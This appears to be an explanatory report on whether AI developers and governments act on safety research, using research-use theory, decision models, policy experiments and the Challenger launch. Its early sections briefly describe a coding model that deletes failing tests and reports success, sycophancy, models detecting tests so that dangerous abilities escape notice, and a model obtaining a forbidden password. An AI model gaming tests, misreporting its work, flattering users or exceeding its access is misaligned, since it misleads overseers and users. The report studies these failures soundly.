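# Do AI developers and governments act on alignment research? The record of safety warnings heeded and ignored

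## What counts as acting on a safety finding

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment researchers, and others who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, produce evidence about how these systems can fail. Company executives decide whether to train or release a system, and governments decide whether to restrict it. Outsiders cannot easily determine how often the evidence changes those decisions, because most of them happen in private and each has several causes, including commercial ones. When nothing goes wrong, outsiders can seldom tell whether somebody heeded a warning, the warning was mistaken, or the company was lucky.

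The evidence is also weak when it would be most useful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave people exposed to harm. Declining to act on a finding can therefore be a mistake or a sound judgement about weak evidence, and the terms used to describe a response must allow for both.

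### Findings, warnings and the people who decide

A *safety finding* is a research result, test result or observation that bears on whether an AI system may cause harm. It becomes a *warning* when somebody brings it to a person who could change a decision because of it. Decision-makers *heed* a warning when it changes their decision, *override* it when they consider it and set it aside, and *miss* it when it never reaches them or they don't take it in. People often call both overriding and missing a warning "ignoring" it, but the difference matters because a better reporting channel can only help with missed warnings.

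Many findings concern *misalignment*, in which a model (the trained program inside an AI system) pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. In *reward hacking*, a model cheats to earn a high score in training or testing, for instance by editing the test instead of doing the task. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests; OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-known example. Testers look for such behaviour in a model's actions and in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which people or programs can read. Other findings concern abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.

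The decision at stake is often a *release decision*, which covers whether to make a model available, to the public or inside the company, and on what terms. Many large developers have a *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers commonly publish a *system card* with a new model, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

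Findings come from developers' own safety teams, universities, nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. An *external evaluator* is any body outside the developer that tests models or reviews safety claims. Fewer people have the authority to act on findings. Executives and boards make release decisions, and legislatures and regulators make any rules that exist. Bengio and colleagues write that important release decisions "partially rely" on test results, and that as of early 2026 there was no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. The same company may therefore run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release the model, while outsiders work with whatever access it gives them.

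### Five steps from finding to effect

Scholars who study how governments and professions use research often describe the process as a ladder. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) uses six rungs: researchers send their results to practitioners, who read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and apply them. Based on a survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists, it concludes that the main barrier was reaching the first rung. The respondents rated their own influence, so the results for the upper rungs call for caution.

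For AI, it helps to divide the ladder differently, because people dispute test results and a company can undo a change with its next model. Suppose a developer is preparing a coding model. In testing, the model sometimes deletes a test that its code has failed and then reports success.

1. Someone has to notice the finding. The evidence sits in 30 transcripts out of 40,000, and nobody opens them because the average score looks good.
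2. People have to believe it. A tester shows the transcripts to the team lead, who puts them down to a bug in the testing software.
3. It has to reach someone with authority. The lead is convinced and files a report, but the slides for the release meeting have room only for headline scores, and the executive who signs off never hears of it.
4. It has to change the decision. The executive hears the whole case, judges that users will catch the deleted tests, and releases on schedule.
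5. The change has to last. The executive delays the launch and orders a check for deleted tests in every later model. Two models on, a new manager drops the check to meet a deadline.

An executive who never hears about the transcripts has missed the warning, while one who hears about them and releases the model anyway has overridden it, perhaps reasonably. A check that is later dropped is harder to classify, because the company heeded the warning and then stopped. An observer who looks only at the launch will record it as a success.

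Research on accidents supports a similar division. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of failure: members fail to recognise a warning because it does not fit their beliefs, managers receive it and discount it, or staff recognise it but the organisation's rules and divisions of responsibility block an effective response. Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman's scheme, which West summarises in *Best In Brief* as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, also covers a case the coding example leaves out, in which an executive believes a warning completely but ranks it below others. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes this as normal for people in charge. Warnings are rare in experts' work, but senior officials hear them constantly, usually with a request for money, and have learned to look for what the person giving the warning stands to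 gain.

All of these schemes assume that somebody makes a decision at some point. The Harvard scholar Carol Weiss doubted that this always happens in *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association. She described people in many offices taking small steps that each close off some options, until they have settled on a course of action and only in retrospect recognise it as a decision. She called this accretion. Customer promises and marketing bookings could fix a release date in the same way, well before the meeting that formally approves it. A warning raised at that meeting would then reach the right person too late.

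### Three uses of research

According to *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016), Robert Rich separated instrumental from conceptual use of research in 1977, Weiss developed the conceptual kind under the name "enlightenment", and Karin Knorr added the symbolic kind. Writers often credit Weiss with the three-way distinction.

A finding is used instrumentally when it changes a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This counts as instrumental use because the test results changed how the developers released the models, even though the releases went ahead. Whether that response was enough is a separate question.

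Conceptual use is a change in how people think that isn't tied to a particular decision. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape detection. A tester who knows this will put less trust in a clean result from any model, including future ones.

Symbolic use happens when people cite research to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds. For example, a developer might fix its launch date, then commission an outside test and quote the one favourable sentence from the findings in its system card. Knorr also had in mind officials who announce a study to show they are dealing with a problem while they put off acting on it.

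The boundaries between these uses are not sharp. Alkin and King quote Donald Pelz's illustration from 1978. If evidence persuades an official to choose A over B, the use is instrumental. If the official has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that private conviction, the use is conceptual. If the official then shows the evidence to a legislative committee, the use is symbolic. One test report could serve all three purposes in a week. To tell the uses apart, an observer needs to know the order of events and, ideally, what the decision-maker would have done without the report.

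How often research appears to be used depends heavily on what kind of use an observer counts. Weiss and another evaluation scholar, Michael Quinn Patton, disagreed about this in 1987, although, according to Alkin and King, both accepted that evaluations had led to decisions in a number of cases. Weiss looked for cases where a study was the only or overriding basis for a decision, while Patton accepted a looser influence. Weiss had also worked with large agencies and Congress, and Patton with small local programmes where a study might prompt a modest adjustment. Decisions about AI vary in the same way. Retraining a model to remove one fault is a small decision inside one company, while passing a national law is a large one involving many parties, so the rate at which research is used in the first setting is a poor guide to the second.

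Weiss herself expected little instrumental use of research. Conaway quotes her 1977 remark that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." Two years later, she wrote that an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" has to occur for a commissioned study to settle a decision. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists these circumstances: a well-defined decision, people with the power to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear, powerful findings that arrive while those people are still considering the issue and that do not conflict with strong political interests. Pre-release tests of AI models do better on this list than most social research, because the developer orders them for a specific decision with a date. But their findings are less clear, and conflict with strong interests may be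 an even bigger problem when a competitor is about to launch.

Conceptual use is easier to find and harder to disprove, because almost any well-known result has shaped somebody's thinking. It can also do harm, because, as Weiss warned, wrong generalisations spread in the same way as right ones.

### Why the public sees mostly failures

Investigators look for warnings after a disaster and generally find some. Barry Turner read 84 British accident inquiry reports and found, in Choo's summary, that disasters develop over long periods in which warning signals go unnoticed. But accident inquiries are held only after accidents, so they leave out cases where heeding a warning prevented one. If we study only inquiries, the proportion of heeded warnings will look tiny, whatever it actually is.

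Hindsight may add to the distortion. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar historical event or clinical case and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some also read a closing sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, and for most of them that sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds. Fischhoff asked other participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have foreseen. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890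 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, but it is less well established than its fame suggests.

Selection misleads even a reader with perfect judgement. Suppose a company receives 200 warnings over several years. Twenty are correct and 180 are false, and nobody can tell in advance which are which.

| | Heeded | Not heeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 15 | 5 | 20 |
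| False warnings | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| All warnings | 75 | 125 | 200 |

Suppose a company receives 20 correct warnings and heeds 15 of them, or 75%. The public sees only the five failures that follow from the rest. Behind each one a journalist finds a memo that the company did not act on, and readers conclude that the company always ignores warnings. A second company that received only five correct warnings and heeded none would also have five public failures with a memo behind each, so outsiders could not tell the two companies apart.

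The first company's managers heeded 75 warnings, of which 60 were false, so four out of five delays and retests prevented nothing. Of the 125 warnings they did not heed, 120 were also false. A manager there learns from experience that setting a warning aside is safe 96% of the time, which is a dangerous lesson if the remaining 4% includes something catastrophic. Heeding all 200 would have prevented the five failures, but it would also have meant acting on 120 more false alarms, or 24 for each failure. That would be worth it to prevent an epidemic, but possibly not to prevent a week of flattering chatbot replies.

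Real warnings do not fit neatly into the table. Many are probabilities, and a tester who estimates a 10% chance of serious harm is not wrong just because no harm follows. If a company does not act on a correct warning and no visible damage follows, the public count of five is too low.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to count the false alarms in health and environmental regulation. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, and counted a case as a false alarm if a regulator had acted and later science showed, with high confidence, that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases qualified. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the count used questionable criteria and labelled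 highly uncertain risks as real. The dispute is relevant to AI, where the science is younger. Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out anything a company does voluntarily, so it would exclude most release decisions.

Meyer raises a different doubt, based on research into conflict warnings from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. Meyer found that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings people gave and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Some memos that look damning in hindsight were vague or hedged.

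In AI there is also a bias in the opposite direction, because developers write their own system cards. They have far more reason to describe a test result that led to a new safeguard than one that an executive set aside. Someone who reads only system cards could conclude that companies heed nearly every finding.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models and laboratory experiments can show why and under what conditions a sensible person might leave good evidence unused, but not how often this happens at an AI developer. Histories from other industries include complete files with internal memos and sworn testimony, which AI mostly lacks. However, the technology is different, and most of the files exist because something went wrong.

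Tracing a finding forward from the original paper into later training methods and tests avoids that bias, because it starts from the research rather than the disaster. It is also the best way to detect conceptual use. But adoption alone does not reveal the developer's motive, since a technique that makes a model safer may also make it sell better.

Case reports on particular releases can establish who knew what and when, which helps distinguish a missed warning from an overridden one, but the company itself often writes them. Audits of promises start from a fixed list of commitments, so they can measure the share that were kept, which case reports cannot. However, auditors can check only conduct they can see, and a company may keep a promise that required no sacrifice. Employees see the warnings that never led to public harm, but those who speak are not a random sample, and confidentiality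 agreements may limit what they can report. Laws and regulations are public and dated, so an observer can compare them with earlier findings. Timing does not prove influence, because legislators rarely explain what they would have done without the research.

Measuring directly how often developers act on safety warnings would require a dated record of every warning a developer received and how it responded to each, completed before anyone knew the outcomes.

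## Models and experiments on why evidence goes unused

Without such a record, researchers who want to know why people leave good evidence unused can model the decision or run experiments on people who make similar ones. In the simplest model, which assumes no bias, confusion or bad faith, a company believes a warning, weighs it correctly and releases its AI system anyway.

### How a sound warning can fail to change a sensible decision

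Suppose one in a hundred AI models of a certain kind causes serious harm after release. A developer's safety team has a test that flags 60% of the harmful models (its hit rate) and 20% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The test flags the company's newest model. How likely is that model to cause serious harm?

Imagine 1,000 such models. Ten are harmful, and the test flags six of them. It also flags 198 of the 990 harmless ones. So six of the 204 flagged models are harmful, or one in 34. Bayes' formula gives the same answer:

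(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.006 ÷ 0.204 ≈ 2.9%

The warning has roughly tripled the estimated risk, but 33 out of 34 such warnings are still false alarms.

Now suppose that serious harm would cost $20 billion in all. The developer would bear a fifth of that, $4 billion, in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. Delaying the release long enough to fix the fault would cost $200 million. If the developer releases the model without the fix, its expected loss from harm is $4 billion ÷ 34, or about $120 million. That is less than the delay would cost, so the developer releases the model. Society's expected loss is $20 billion ÷ 34, or about $590 million, so waiting would be better for society.

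Delay is financially worthwhile for a party when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the delay divided by the loss that party would suffer from the harm. This threshold is 1% for society and 5% for the developer. When the estimated risk after a warning is between 1% and 5%, the developer has a financial reason to override the warning, while everyone else has a reason to want it heeded.

Over 1,000 releases, the costs add up as follows, assuming that a delay always prevents the harm. Society's costs include the developer's.

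| Rule | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model at once | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| Delay the 204 flagged models | $57 billion | $121 billion |
| Delay every model | $200 billion | $200 billion |

The developer does best by releasing every model whatever the test result, so it has no commercial reason to run the test. Acting on the result saves society $79 billion compared with ignoring it.

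Better evidence can lead the developer to wait. If the safety team cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 11%, a flag would mean a 5.2% risk, just above the developer's threshold. Alternatively, a second flag from a test as good as the original would raise the risk to 8.3%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Tests that share a faulty assumption will tend to be wrong together. The developer would also wait on the original warning alone if it had to bear a little more than 34% of the harm instead of 20%.

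These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody can reliably measure a false-alarm rate for a kind of harm that has hardly ever happened. Society's loss from the delay may also differ from the developer's. If customers switch to a rival for three months, the developer loses revenue but society loses little, which widens the gap. If the model would have helped doctors treat patients, society loses too, which narrows it. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it bears a smaller share of very large harms, and the gap is therefore likely to be widest for the worst outcomes.

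### Racing against other developers

The cost of delay, fixed in that calculation, depends in practice on what competitors do, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI system.

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

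Two settings control how fierce the race is. When the first, µ, is large, skill mostly decides who wins, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions. The second, enmity (*e*), measures how much teams mind losing. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*,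 so a team with four rivals expects to lose less from the cut than a team with one.

With µ at 3 and enmity at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities that the race ends in disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability only | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's capability | 30% | 54% |

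In every row, the race is more dangerous with more teams and with more knowledge. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is, and it gives up as much safety as it must to stay in front. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so a lead of 0.3 at full enmity (*e* = 1) means a 70% chance of disaster. Reducing *e* to 0.5 lowers the figures in the bottom row to 16% and 33%.

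However, adding teams makes the race safer if µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Such a team takes risks only if its capability is low, so a disaster requires every team to be weak, and more teams make it more likely that at least one is strong. At µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low.

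In this model, the knowledge that increases the danger is knowledge of who is ahead, so the table is not an argument against publishing safety research. The nearest real equivalent of that knowledge is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous its own AI would be, so a safety researcher could tell it nothing new about that danger. Teams take the risk anyway because, at full enmity, losing the race is as bad for them as a disaster.

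The assumptions are severe: there is a single race with a single prize, and precautions always slow developers down. Real developers release one model after another and can lose customers over a bad one, and some safety techniques also improve the product. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge leaving out differing levels of enmity between teams and imprecise knowledge of capabilities. The percentages are useful for comparing one row with another, but not as forecasts.

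### Whether officials believe the evidence

In both models, everyone accepts the evidence at face value. Researchers have run experiments to test whether real decision-makers do the same, mostly with public officials, who are easier to recruit than company executives.

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports a national survey in which American local and state policymakers were shown established expert findings on three policy debates. Republicans were more likely to welcome some of the findings and Democrats others, but officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether it was welcome or not. This counts against the common suspicion that politicians accept findings that suit their party and reject the rest. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's published code for *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical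 results, which makes a computing error unlikely but doesn't test the finding on new officials. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment on US local officials in which strong evidence also shifted attitudes.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured beliefs in more detail. They asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities how much an early-childhood programme would achieve in their own municipality. Each official had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could trade some of them for the result of a real trial. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the trial was large.

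Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials clung to their earlier views or discounted bad news, but about a quarter of them didn't update their views at all. Officials also seemed to give less weight to sample size than statistical theory recommends, although the researchers call that calculation only suggestive.

Disbelief explains some unused evidence but probably not most of it, at least among officials with little stake in the answer. A mayor loses nothing by changing an estimate on a tablet, and Hjort and colleagues measured these beliefs within minutes. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch may be harder to persuade.

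### From attention to action

Officials can't use evidence they never open. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets their attention on AI policy. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information, some received a narrative, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Three of the six email versions emphasised economic and international competition, and the other three emphasised social and ethical effects. The narratives covered topics such as competition between the United States and China and the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

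Engagement meant clicking through to further material, or registering for or attending a webinar in December 2021. Offices that received expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and those that received a narrative engaged 34% more. Schiff and Schiff treat the two kinds of message as equally effective. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI legislation.

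These are relative increases, so we can't tell from them what share of offices responded, and a click is a very small commitment. The result is encouraging for anyone trying to warn a legislature, because evidence attracts attention. It is also a little worrying, because a good story attracts about as much and may not be representative.

Research can also get policymakers' attention but change only what they say. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, arranged for academics to email research fact sheets to state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the year from April 2020, legislators randomly chosen to receive the fact sheets published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 containing research language than the control group did. Their posts used more technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods,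 but referred less often to producing or sharing new knowledge. Word counts can't show whether a fact sheet changed a legislator's mind or supplied respectable wording for an opinion they already held.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) measured an outcome closer to a decision. A staff member who worked for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one-to-one on a random selection of veterans' bills, and Zelizer compared support for those bills with support for the others. The briefings raised cosponsorship, in which a legislator formally signs on to a bill, by 60% over its usual rate.

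Most briefings were favourable, but one described a flaw in the drafting of a bill, which makes it the closest thing to a warning in these experiments. Legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single bill, but it fits the broader result that a trusted insider who explains a problem in person can change what politicians do. Zelizer also found that briefings had more effect when the staff member and the legislator were similar, and that they increased polarisation because they persuaded legislators who already leaned towards a bill but not the sceptics.

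Hjort and colleagues tested whether showing mayors research evidence changes policy. At a convention in Brasília in 2016, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on taxpayer reminder letters. A presenter handed out a written summary and described trials in which the letters had increased tax payments. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

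Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about four percentage points. Hjort and colleagues also can't be sure that the research findings were what persuaded the mayors. The session may have reminded them about unpaid taxes, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The study did find lasting changes in what mayors and their tax staff believed about the letters, and no increase in another common tax policy, which counts against the idea that the mayors had simply become keener to collect tax.

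### Why tested ideas stay on the shelf

The Brazilian result concerns a single policy that researchers had already selected as a success. Measuring how often organisations use their own test results requires following every test, including the disappointing ones. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) did this for 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities.

City departments had run the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses findings from psychology to improve public services. In a typical trial, the city sent different versions of a letter or email to different groups of residents, then compared how many in each group paid a bill or registered a business. On average, the new versions raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15%. Over the year from March 2021, DellaVigna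 and colleagues asked every department what it had sent since its trial, and got an answer for all 73 trials.

Conditions strongly favored using the evidence. The cities had asked for the trials, their staff had helped design them, and their lawyers and communications teams had cleared the wording in advance. The changes were also cheap. Even so, the cities adopted the tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

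The strength of the result made little difference to the adoption rate. Cities adopted 25% of the versions that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive effect too small to be statistically significant, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but that difference could be due to chance.

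Cities were much more likely to adopt a letter or email after a trial if they had already been sending a version of it beforehand. In those cases the trial changed only the wording, and cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21. When a city had created the communication for the trial, it adopted it in only 6 of 52 cases. Whether the communication already existed predicted adoption better than the strength of the results, the features of the city and the type of message combined. DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 researchers and practitioners to forecast the gap between the two adoption rates. On average they expected 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

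The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report also imply the following counts.

| | Significant positive result | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the communication | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| City created it for the trial | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

The numbers are small, but the results in the top row look like those of an organisation that acts on evidence. In the bottom row, the evidence seems to have made no difference. The cities stopped sending even two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

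DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause is *organisational inertia*, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already provide for. An annual tax letter already has staff and a budget, so changing the wording takes little work. When a letter was created only for the trial, no one is responsible for it once the trial ends, and someone has to decide to keep sending it. The data fit this account, since whenever a city did not adopt a new communication, it sent nothing at all afterwards.

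They also found that the gap was about the same for emails, so printing costs can't be the main reason for it. The gap also appeared between trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities are run can't be the main reason either. But nobody randomly assigned trials to old or new communications, so an unmeasured difference between the two groups could still account for part of the gap.

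The research team then asked staff responsible for 25 of the trials that had worked but gone unused, along with 45 officials from other cities, what would help them adopt successful messages. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. One official said that when evaluation is not part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list". In Watkins and Bazerman's terms, this is a failure of prioritisation, since people believed the finding but ranked it below their other work.

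The researchers estimate that the cities gained about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every version that worked. That estimate leaves out indirect benefits. After 22% of the trials, officials said the experience had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or to run more trials. These conceptual uses were more common after significant results, but whether the original letter was old or new made little difference. The officials reported these uses themselves, so the findings deserve some caution.

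There are hints of the same pattern elsewhere. DellaVigna and colleagues cite research on innovations funded by the US development agency USAID. Innovations that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build their own, although the ones using existing networks may also have been cheaper. In the team's reanalysis of the Brazilian data, the session on reminder letters appeared to persuade a far larger share of the municipalities that already sent a letter than of those that did not, but that estimate is imprecise and a different model fits the data about as well.

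### When a bad decision turns out well

An organisation may also fail to act on a warning because nothing went wrong the last time. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In principle, it is an ideal warning because it reveals a weakness without causing a disaster.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, along with NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss similarly to the one who succeeded, but rated the one who failed significantly differently.

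A second set of studies looked at what people did next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures but left out a paragraph about near misses for one group. Those who read the paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from quick association, while people work out the probability by following rules, so the feeling can change without the estimate changing.

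A good outcome justifies some reassurance. Suppose a manager thinks that each release of a certain kind carries either a 1% or a 10% chance of serious harm, and considers both equally likely. The average is 5.5%, and after five harmless releases the manager's estimate should fall to about 4.4%, which is far from showing that such releases are safe. A near miss should often raise the estimate. If a model under test obtains a password that it should never have been able to reach, the tester has found a security failure, even if the model happens not to use the password.

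*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Leaders may be able to change that interpretation. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News) describes research on in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation in one agency's records, but it comes from real missions, whereas the ratings concerned a manager in a research exercise.

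If boards judge executives as Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the manager, an executive who overrides a sound warning and gets lucky will look just like one who made a good decision. If this happens often enough, it can lead to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a known fault as routine.

### From city letters to AI companies

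None of these experiments tested how AI executives decide whether to release a model after seeing a safety finding. The participants were mostly officials, and their decisions were often trivial. The 27% adoption rate therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit for AI developers. They might use less of their evidence when using it costs them money. But they might also use more, because a chief executive can order a change in a day and the stakes can be higher. A city manager can forget about a letter because nothing terrible follows, but a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder to forget.

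The difference between officials and executives matters just as much. An executive who delays an AI model may lose customers to a competitor, whereas no rival city gains when a mayor takes another month over a tax letter. Most of these experiments therefore have no real counterpart to the cost of delay in the first theoretical model or the enmity in the second. Researchers have tested commercial pressure on people who report problems, for instance by changing who paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but that research concerns how honestly people report a finding more than what a company does with it.

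Inertia probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The forecasters in the US cities study expected companies to adopt more of their test results than cities do. DellaVigna and colleagues knew of no comprehensive data on this. They suspected that companies have the same bottleneck, since somebody still has to act after a test ends. Software that switches to the winning version automatically would be an exception.

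For an AI developer that already tests every model before release, adding a check for flattery is like a city changing its annual tax letter, because it is a small change to a routine that has staff and a deadline. Acting on a finding that calls for a new monitoring system, with its own engineers and someone on duty at night, is more like continuing to send a letter that the city created only for the trial.

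The explanations therefore lead to different predictions about developers' behavior. If cost is the main obstacle, developers should act on findings that are cheap to act on and override expensive ones, even when those fit existing routines. If inertia is the main obstacle, they should adopt even weakly supported findings that fit an existing routine and neglect strongly supported ones that don't. Near-miss bias would make them more tolerant of risk after each release that happened to go well. The first two explanations will often be hard to tell apart, because a fix that suits an existing routine is usually also cheap. The most informative cases are findings that were expensive to act on but fitted an existing routine, or were cheap to act on but had nobody to take charge of them.

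## Warnings ignored and heeded in other industries

Outside the experiments, engineers, regulators and drug companies have had to respond to warnings with lives and large sums of money at stake, and some later had to explain themselves under oath. In three of the six cases below, people set aside a sound warning, in two they acted on one, and in the last they acted on a warning that proved wrong.

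### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had burned through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because cold would stiffen the seals.

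The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest earlier flight, when the seals were at 53°F, gas had got past a seal and turned the grease behind it jet black. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F.

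Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the most worried engineers, replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he had no figures when asked to quantify the danger. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

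Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they could see that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching.

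Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. At every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night its staff were trying to show that they weren't, and, Lund said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to delay the launch.

They could have made a stronger case with data they already had. That night, people looked only at flights with seal damage, and among those flights the damage seems unrelated to temperature. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

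Thiokol's managers and Mulloy listened to the engineers' warning and overruled them. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to pass the dispute up, and neither the launch director nor the two most senior officials in charge of the launch knew about it. The launch director testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but the Presidential Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched.

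### How a known fault became acceptable

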